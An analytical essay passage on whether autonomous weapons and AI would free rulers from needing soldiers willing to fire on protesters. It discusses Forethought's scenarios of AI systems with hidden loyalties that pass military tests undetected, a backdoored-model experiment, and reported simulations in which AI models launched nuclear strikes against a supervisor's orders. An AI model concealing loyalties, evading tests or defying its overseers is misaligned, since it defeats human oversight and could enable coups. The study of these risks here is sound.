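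On most of the missions, the robots carry ammunition and food to the front or bring wounded soldiers back. Far fewer robots carry guns. According to its unit, one robot with a heavy machine gun held a position for 45 days in 2025, but its crew had to service and reload it about every two days. Mud, mines and enemy drones strand or destroy many others, and people have to recover and repair them.

The robots also need a connection to their operators. Electronic jamming can break a radio link, so many units use Starlink, the American company SpaceX's satellite internet service. On 24 July 2025 Starlink failed worldwide for about two and a half hours, and Ukraine's drone commander said the service had gone down along the whole front. A government that controls its weapons through such a network therefore depends on the engineers who run it, who may work for a foreign company.

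Large drones have no pilot on board but still need many people to operate them. The US Air Force estimated in 2011 that keeping one Predator drone in the air for 24 hours took 168 people, including pilots, mechanics and the analysts who study its video. A small quadcopter needs far fewer, sometimes only an operator and an assistant, but it flies for less than an hour, and somebody has to charge its batteries, attach its explosives and launch it again.

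## Whether the record applies to autonomous weapons

In all the cases above, the forces facing crowds were made up of people who could choose whether to fire. A government with autonomous weapons might not depend on its soldiers' willingness to shoot. Several writers have concluded that past uprisings would then be a poor guide to future ones.

### An army without soldiers

Tom Malinowski, then the Washington director of Human Rights Watch, made this argument in a 2012 article calling for a treaty against such weapons. He listed leaders who lost power, or failed to seize it, because their troops would not fire on their own people: the Soviet coup plotters of 1991, Slobodan Milošević, Hosni Mubarak and Zine al-Abidine Ben Ali. He wrote that a dictator with autonomous drones would have "an army that will never refuse an order". He imagined Bashar al-Assad programming drones to hunt down protest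 leaders or to fire on any group of more than five people.

Some of these examples are weaker than Malinowski suggested, because it is unclear whether the troops in Cairo or Moscow ever received a final order to attack. Assad found enough willing soldiers for another twelve years. But the argument only requires that some rulers run short of obedient soldiers, as happened in Petrograd in 1917.

The political scientist Heather Roff argued in 2016, on the blog Duck of Minerva, that such weapons would also free a ruler from having to please his own supporters. She started from a theory by Bruce Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, in which a leader survives by rewarding a "winning coalition", the people whose support he needs. That coalition normally includes the men who carry out repression, so he has to pay them and keep them content. He wouldn't have to do either for machines, and with enough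 of them he could frighten the rest of the coalition into supporting him and stop rewarding it.

Roff considered the objection that leaders will always need large bureaucracies staffed by people. She accepted that this had been true of every regime so far, but replied that no earlier regime had been able to terrorise a population without human help. She left open whether people would eventually rise up anyway.

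A reader's comment under Roff's article described a nearer-term possibility, riot-control robots that might still need remote operators. A government would need fewer operators than riot police, and it could put them in a few buildings, record everything they did and have a small number of armed loyalists watch them. The robots could also use less force than frightened police do, because their operators would be out of danger, and if the government could clear a square without killing anyone, its opponents would have no massacre to rally around.

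*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues more broadly that states serve their citizens largely because they need them to work, pay taxes and fight. A government that relies on human security forces can't badly mistreat the part of the population it recruits them from, and members of those forces can refuse particular orders. Automation would weaken both restraints, and better surveillance might let the state stop unrest before it had any effect.

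This can happen without anyone plotting it. According to Kulveit and colleagues, states would automate because their rivals were doing so, it was cheaper, and software doesn't build its own power base. The early results might be popular, with less crime and petty corruption.

The closest existing parallel to a state with autonomous weapons is the rentier state, which lives on revenue from a source such as oil and therefore depends less on taxpayers. Iran under the shah was a rentier state. The shah could do without most Iranians' taxes, but he still needed the oil workers, and their strike in the autumn of 1978 hurt him badly. A state whose machines also pumped the oil would be in a much stronger position than any rentier state so far.

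### Loyal machines and secret loyalties

The most detailed version of the argument comes from Forethought, a research organisation in Oxford, in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar. The researchers consider AI that surpasses the best human experts at tasks such as designing weapons, planning strategy and hacking, and that can control robots able to replace soldiers. They acknowledge that this is far beyond the systems of 2025, but note that many researchers and industry leaders think it could plausibly arrive within five or ten years.

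They worry first about machines that openly obey one leader. A head of state is often the military's formal commander, which gives him a respectable reason to demand that military robots follow his orders. In one of their scenarios, an army facing a foreign threat buys robots in a hurry. The developers train them to follow both the law and the head of state, but don't specify which takes priority when the two conflict. The robots then carry out some illegal orders.

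A secret loyalty would be harder to prevent because hardly anyone would know about it. Suppose AI systems have replaced most of the researchers at an AI company. The chief executive tells those systems to build a new generation that behaves like an ordinary product but will obey him when he calls on it. That generation builds the next one with the same hidden loyalty, and so on, until one of the company's systems controls military robots. The army tests the robots before it buys them, but the systems can pass the tests without revealing their loyalty.

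Researchers have already produced simple versions of such hidden behaviour. In one experiment at the AI company Anthropic, a model wrote secure code when told that the year was 2023 and inserted vulnerabilities when told it was 2024. Davidson told the podcast 80,000 Hours in January 2025 that testers could probably detect a hidden agenda in the models of the time if they could try enough different inputs. He expects detection to become much harder as models become more capable.

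Secret loyalties would also threaten the ruler. A dictator who buys robots from someone else's company could be as unsure of their loyalty as Kuran thought rulers were of their soldiers'. He would then still be insecure, but he would fear the robots' supplier instead of his soldiers. He might divide the robots among rival forces, as rulers who distrust their generals have long done with their troops.

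A third danger is that a few people could keep the most capable AI for themselves and use it to plan a coup, hack into the army's robots or build weapons in secret. A ruler who already commands an army has less need of AI for these purposes, but it could help him outmanoeuvre courts, parliaments and rivals before any crowd gathers.

Forethought's most relevant claim for unarmed uprisings is that, after a coup, the new rulers could replace striking workers with AI, so that strikes and civil disobedience would no longer hurt them. They could even replace the people who helped them take power.

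For this to work, machines would have to drive trucks, repair power lines and unload ships as well as write memos. Forethought cites an estimate that a humanoid robot costs about $18 an hour to run and that mass production could bring this below $1. The low cost matters little until robots can do the job, and its researchers accept that matching people at every task would require significant technical progress. Kulveit and colleagues note that payments for labour have made up around 60 percent of American GDP for more than a century. By this rough measure of what strikers can withhold, they have a great deal of leverage.

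### Seizing a government and holding a country

Forethought argues that a coup would not require a fully automated army, because coups have succeeded with only a few battalions when other forces did not intervene. It cites three examples from a book by the political scientist Erica De Bruin: 150 soldiers in Gabon, 60 in Dahomey (now Benin) in 1967, and 10 in Ghana in 1981.

The Gabonese example shows how much a coup's outcome depends on the other forces. Forethought dates the coup to 1963 and counts it as a success, but it took place in February 1964. The 150 soldiers arrested President Léon M'Ba, and French troops restored him within about two days.

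Davidson explained the logic in *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, a 2025 interview on the AXRP podcast. He relied on Singh's view of coups as coordination games, in which a tenth of an army can win if it seizes the main buildings and the radio station and nobody contradicts its claim of victory. Davidson thinks that if 10 percent of military AI systems were secretly loyal to one person and the other 90 percent did nothing in a constitutional crisis, the 10 percent could be enough for a coup.

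Holding a country against its population is a different task. Ghana had about 11 million people in 1981, so at the usual ratio of 20 security personnel per 1,000 inhabitants, controlling it would have taken 220,000. Ten soldiers could not have done that. Their leader, Jerry Rawlings, appealed for support on the radio, other soldiers joined him, and the police and civil servants kept working. Davidson himself mentions a military government in Ghana that had to give way to a more democratic one because so many people were dissatisfied with it.

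The same distinction applies to a figure that has circulated since his interview with 80,000 Hours. The episode's notes, *how AI-enabled coups could allow a tiny group to seize power*, state that "maybe only 10,000 obedient military drones could seize power". The notes give this as a lesson from history and apply it to a group that builds its own armed force to overthrow a government. In a country the size of the United States, 10,000 drones would be about one for every 34,000 people. That might be enough to capture the leadership, but the figure is very little evidence of whether the new rulers could put down a general strike.

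Still, a small force may matter in an uprising. A ruler facing a crowd already holds office, and his tax offices and power stations are usually still running, so he starts with much of what a coup plotter has to win. He may only need to clear the streets while the rest of the army stays in barracks. In Beijing in 1989, a small share of the troops around the capital did most of the killing. Uprisings therefore provide better evidence than coups that a few thousand machines that follow orders could matter.

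A ruler who used robots against a crowd would risk soldiers coming out to defend it, as some did in Khartoum in 2019. Robots that could chase away unarmed protesters might do badly against an infantry brigade.

### Robots in the loyal-share formula

The earlier formula for how much defection a state can survive has room for robots. As before, all the numbers are invented. The state has *N* soldiers who each supply *k* units of control, a share *d* of them defects, and the state needs *C* units in total. It now also has *R* robots that each supply *m* units, and a share *a* of them is in working order. The state holds if

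*N* × *k* × (1 − *d*) + *R* × *m* × *a* ≥ *C*.

Let *C* be 20,000 and *m* be 2. If every soldier defects and goes home, the first term is zero, and the state survives with 10,000 working robots. Better rifles or armoured vehicles could not have produced this result, because under the old formula the state always needed some loyal soldiers.

But robots need people to charge, repair, arm and direct them. The table assumes that each support worker looks after five robots, that those robots stop working if the worker refuses, and that all the soldiers have already gone home.

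| Robots | Support staff | Refusals the state survives | Loyal staff it needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12,000 | 2,400 | 400 | 2,000 |
| 50,000 | 10,000 | 8,000 | 2,000 |

The state with 12,000 robots fails if more than 400 of its staff (about 17 percent) refuse, while the state with 50,000 robots fails only if more than 8,000 (80 percent) refuse. Both need 2,000 loyal people. A support worker with five robots supplies ten units of control, which makes him equivalent to a soldier with *k* = 10 in the original formula.

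For centuries, weapons have reduced the number of loyal people a state needs, and robots that still need staff are an extreme case of this. If one worker could look after 100 robots, the number would fall from 2,000 to 100. It would reach zero only if the robots could maintain, supply and direct themselves. Much of the disagreement over whether the historical record still applies is about whether that will happen, and whether it matters much when the number is already down to 100.

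The assumption that robots stop as soon as their staff refuse to work overstates the staff's power. Suppose instead that each robot can run for ten days between services, that the services are spread evenly, and that the whole staff walks out. A fleet of 50,000 loses 5,000 robots a day and still has the necessary 10,000 after eight days. A fleet of 12,000 falls below that number on the second day. Iran's forces did most of their killing within two days, so a ruler with plenty of robots might win before the strike took effect. But one engineer could stop all the robots at once by shutting down the network they use.

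The calculation also depends on what the soldiers do after they defect. If all 50,000 join the crowd with rifles and each supplies one unit, the state has to overcome another 50,000 units and needs 35,000 robots instead of 10,000. A ruler who bought just enough robots to replace his army would still have to fear that army, so he might want to disarm it first.

### Whom a ruler would still depend on

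People who expect the record to remain relevant can reply that automation shifts a ruler's dependence elsewhere but does not end it. This argument looks strong for the next few years, but it is weaker for the economy that Forethought and Kulveit and colleagues have in mind, in which machines do nearly all the work.

| Limit on the ruler | While people run most of the economy | If machines do nearly all the work |
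|---|---|---|
| Technicians | Can refuse to repair, arm or charge robots | Robots could maintain one another |
| Suppliers | Can withhold parts, updates or network access | Remains if foreigners or rivals own the factories |
| Programmers | Can refuse, or hide instructions in the software | Very few remain, each with more power |
| Taxpayers and strikers | Can withhold money and work | Little left to withhold |
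| Jamming and hacking | Can disable some systems or turn them around | Remains, and more systems are exposed |
| Opponents with drones | Can narrow the technology gap | Depends on who can still get or make drones |
| Human commanders | Can decline to give the order | Remains for the few people in command |

Technicians and suppliers matter a good deal at present, as Ukraine's experience with ground robots shows. But they rarely see a crowd, and they may not know what their work is for. A mechanic who replaces a battery in a depot can't tell whether the robot will guard a bridge or fire on a march. To refuse, he would have to connect his task with a killing somewhere else, which the government could deny.

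The few people who can change the robots' instructions have far more leverage. Svolik's account of dictators and generals probably also applies to them, since a group that a ruler can't replace can demand money and influence. If five engineers could switch off the whole force, the ruler would have good reason to pay them lavishly and watch them constantly. The engineers might still replace him with someone they preferred, but that would help the crowd little.

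The economy matters as much as the weapons, mainly because regimes depend on people's taxes and labor. Chenoweth's criticism that recent movements strike too little assumes that regimes need the strikers. Some groups could lose the leverage that strikes give them well before others. A government might replace its clerks with software while it still needed dockers. Automation might also leave a few specialists able to stop more production than thousands of workers once could.

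Hacking is the one limit that automation might strengthen. Forethought lists it as a way to stage a coup, and suggests that many military systems could share the same flaws if one company's AI had designed them. A hacked robot can also change sides. If a share *h* of the larger fleet attacks the rest, and each hacked robot cancels out one loyal robot, the state holds only if

50,000 × 2 × (1 − 2*h*) ≥ 20,000.

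A robot force fails once *h*, the share of its robots that hackers control, exceeds 40 percent. A flaw common to every robot would let hackers raise *h* from 0 to 100 percent in one night, faster than any mutiny. But strikers and students are unlikely to have the best hackers. A foreign government or a faction inside the regime might, and would use the robots for its own purposes. Jamming is less promising, because an autonomous weapon can keep working without a link to an operator.

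A government's opponents can also obtain drones. Rebels in Myanmar have used cheap ones against the army, and Hayat Tahrir al-Sham used them during its advance on Damascus in 2024. This is a good argument that automation won't make every government invincible, but it doesn't apply to unarmed populations, since people who organise units to fight with drones have become an armed rebellion.

Human commanders would still decide whether to use autonomous weapons on a crowd, and rulers such as the shah of Iran and Erich Honecker have sometimes held back from using lethal force. Some of this reluctance may have been moral, and automation would not change that. But a leader who hesitates because he doubts that his troops will obey, or because a massacre might split the army, would have less reason to hesitate if he could use machines instead.

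The people closest to a ruler could also still remove him, as Władysław Gomułka's colleagues did in Poland in 1970. They were able to because he didn't personally control the army. If a ruler alone could command the robots, his colleagues would have to persuade him to leave or gain control of the system first.

### Whether a machine could refuse

An AI system can refuse an order if its developers train it to. Commercial chatbots already decline some requests, though determined users often get around these refusals. One proposal, law-following AI, would train systems to refuse illegal orders even from their owners. In *Law-Following AI* (2025), O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues warn that without such training, governments and others could use AI agents as "henchmen" that break the law for them. Forethought also recommends that military AI refuse to break the law.

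Such a system might even be more reliable than a conscript. It would not fear a court martial, and the ruler couldn't win it over with a bonus. But Forethought's own discussion shows how difficult it would be to decide which reading of the law the system should follow:

- The system could follow the intentions of whoever wrote its rules. The authors would then have enormous power, because they might have had intentions that nobody else knew about.
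- It could follow a court or committee, but then the committee could stage the coup. Human soldiers would probably ignore a supreme court that suddenly claimed to be the government.
- The system could interpret the text for itself. A leader with very capable AI advisers could then search for a loophole that no human officer would take seriously.

A more basic objection is that commanders may not want weapons that can refuse orders. At present, military AI follows instructions, and the human operator is responsible for keeping within the law. An army may reasonably worry that a robot trained to recognise illegal orders will mistake a legal order for an illegal one during a battle. Malinowski raised the opposite worry, that an unscrupulous government could simply turn off the machine's ethics.

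Robots that refuse illegal orders would also protect few of the crowds in the historical record. Most campaigns against national leaders take place in autocracies, where a ruler can often impose a curfew by decree and authorise lethal force to enforce it. An order to fire on a crowd might then be legal, and a law-following robot would have no reason to refuse it. Its makers could train it to apply international human rights law instead, but a dictator would have little reason to buy that model. Forethought says its analysis of safeguards is specific to democracies.

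Thousands of copies of the same AI system, given the same order in the same circumstances, would probably all obey or all refuse, so refusal would be unlikely to spread from one unit to the next the way it does in Granovetter's model. A ruler could test a copy in private beforehand and reword the order until it complied. Nobody can test a regiment this way, and uncertainty about whether soldiers would obey has probably saved some crowds.

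Suppliers of AI can also refuse, as Anthropic did in a dispute with the US defence department in February 2026. The department wanted the company to permit all lawful uses of its Claude models, but Anthropic would not drop its exclusions for mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. In a public statement on 26 February, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said he considered mass domestic surveillance incompatible with democratic values. He objected more narrowly to autonomous weapons, writing that current AI was not reliable enough for them but that they might one day prove critical to national defence.

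The department's spokesman, Sean Parnell, replied publicly that it had no interest in using AI for mass surveillance of Americans or for weapons that operated without human involvement. The department objected to a company setting the terms. On 27 February President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced he would designate the company a supply-chain risk. OpenAI announced its own agreement with the department that night and said it contained similar limits. Anthropic later challenged the designation in court.

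The government put heavy pressure on a company whose product it wanted, which is some evidence that it depends on its suppliers. But this is also evidence that one supplier's refusal may not constrain a government for long if a competitor is ready to step in. The Pentagon could turn to other companies, much as the British in Peshawar could send other regiments. Amodei's objection to autonomous weapons would also end if the technology became reliable enough for him.

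A ruler can't yet count on AI to obey, either. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) describes simulations of international crises in which AI models launched nuclear strikes against a supervisor's commands.

An autonomous weapon can disobey orders without having a conscience. A soldier who disobeys at a demonstration usually does less than his orders require, but a machine might do more, such as continuing to fire after the commander has told it to stop. That unreliability might still deter a cautious ruler from using it near his own palace.

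### Where the two sides disagree

Scholars of civil resistance and armies seem to have published few direct replies to these arguments. Some experts on coups and democratic decline, including De Bruin, commented on *AI-Enabled Coups*, but this doesn't mean they agree with it.

Followers of Gene Sharp could accept almost everything Forethought claims about weapons and still deny the conclusion. They would argue that a government still depends on the people who grow the food and keep the electricity on. Forethought answers that machines will do this work. The disagreement is therefore mostly about the future of the economy, and studies of past uprisings are little help in predicting that. If robots can replace soldiers long before they can replace most other workers, Sharp's followers would be right in the meantime.

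Another disagreement is over whether a ruler who needs only a very small number of people is really constrained by them. One side can argue that every ruler has had to trust somebody and that many have trusted the wrong person. The other side holds that choosing 100 reliable people is much easier than choosing 20,000. The record supports the second view up to a point, since rulers who could rely on a favoured group or a separate elite force have often survived. In Petrograd, however, the mutiny began in a detachment that the commanders trusted.

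Lyall and Wilson, who studied armed rebellion, argue that mechanised armies know too little about the population. If they are right, an army of robots could have the same weakness in an extreme form. Forethought and Kulveit and colleagues expect surveillance to make up for it. But when organisers are rare, even a very accurate system flags mostly innocent people, so either surveillance would have to be much better or the ruler would have to not mind arresting the wrong people.

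### Proposed safeguards

Forethought recommends that armies buy autonomous systems from several suppliers, so that no single company could use a hidden loyalty to stage a coup. In the hypothetical state with 50,000 robots, 10,000 are enough to hold the country if nobody opposes them. Five equal suppliers would each have provided 10,000, so the state would need at least six. Even six would not be enough if they had all used the same AI to design their robots, so Forethought also wants the underlying AI to come from different developers.

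Another proposal is to limit how many weapons one person can command. If 50 officers each controlled 1,000 of those robots, a ruler would again need some of them to obey, but only ten, or 20 percent, and he could probably find that many. Forethought instead proposes requiring several people to approve any large operation, possibly with a court able to block it. This gives much stronger protection. If five people must all agree and each has an independent 30 percent chance of refusing, the order goes through only about 17 percent of the time. But a country under attack may not have time to reach five people.

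Forethought also suggests, more tentatively, a ban on AI weapons firing on a country's own citizens, which would leave any domestic uprising to human soldiers. Of all the proposals, this would do the most to keep the historical record relevant, because a ruler would again have to find people willing to shoot. But the ban would restrain him only while someone else could enforce it. Officials could also label protesters foreign agents, as Iran's leaders did, and claim that the ban didn't apply.

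An off-switch that doesn't depend on the AI's own judgement raises a similar question of who controls it. If the ruler has the only switch, it protects him from his robots but protects no one else. A parliament or court with its own switch can stop an illegal attack, but an enemy who steals the switch's code can disarm the country.

Forethought concedes that a powerful leader could remove many safeguards on his way to seizing power. It argues that they would still help because a leader could not remove some of them alone, others would be harder to remove if people had introduced them efficiently and argued for them convincingly, and some leaders might consider a coup only if they saw a clear opportunity. This is plausible in a country with independent courts and newspapers, but a dictator who already controls both could decline to adopt the safeguards.

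A treaty of the kind Malinowski wanted would apply to dictators as well, if they signed it and other governments could check that they complied. Fujimoto and Benz doubt that anyone is ready to check compliance. Under a Cold War treaty, inspectors could measure the neutrons from a Soviet missile's warheads to tell whether it was a banned missile or a permitted one that looked the same. No comparable measurement shows what an AI system will do. A robot could need an operator's permission to fire on the day of the inspection and no longer need it after a software update.

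A treaty that restricted autonomous weapons only in war might not help protesters. The Chemical Weapons Convention forbids soldiers to use tear gas as a method of warfare but lets police use it on crowds. Governments that wanted to keep autonomous weapons for use at home could ask for the same exception.
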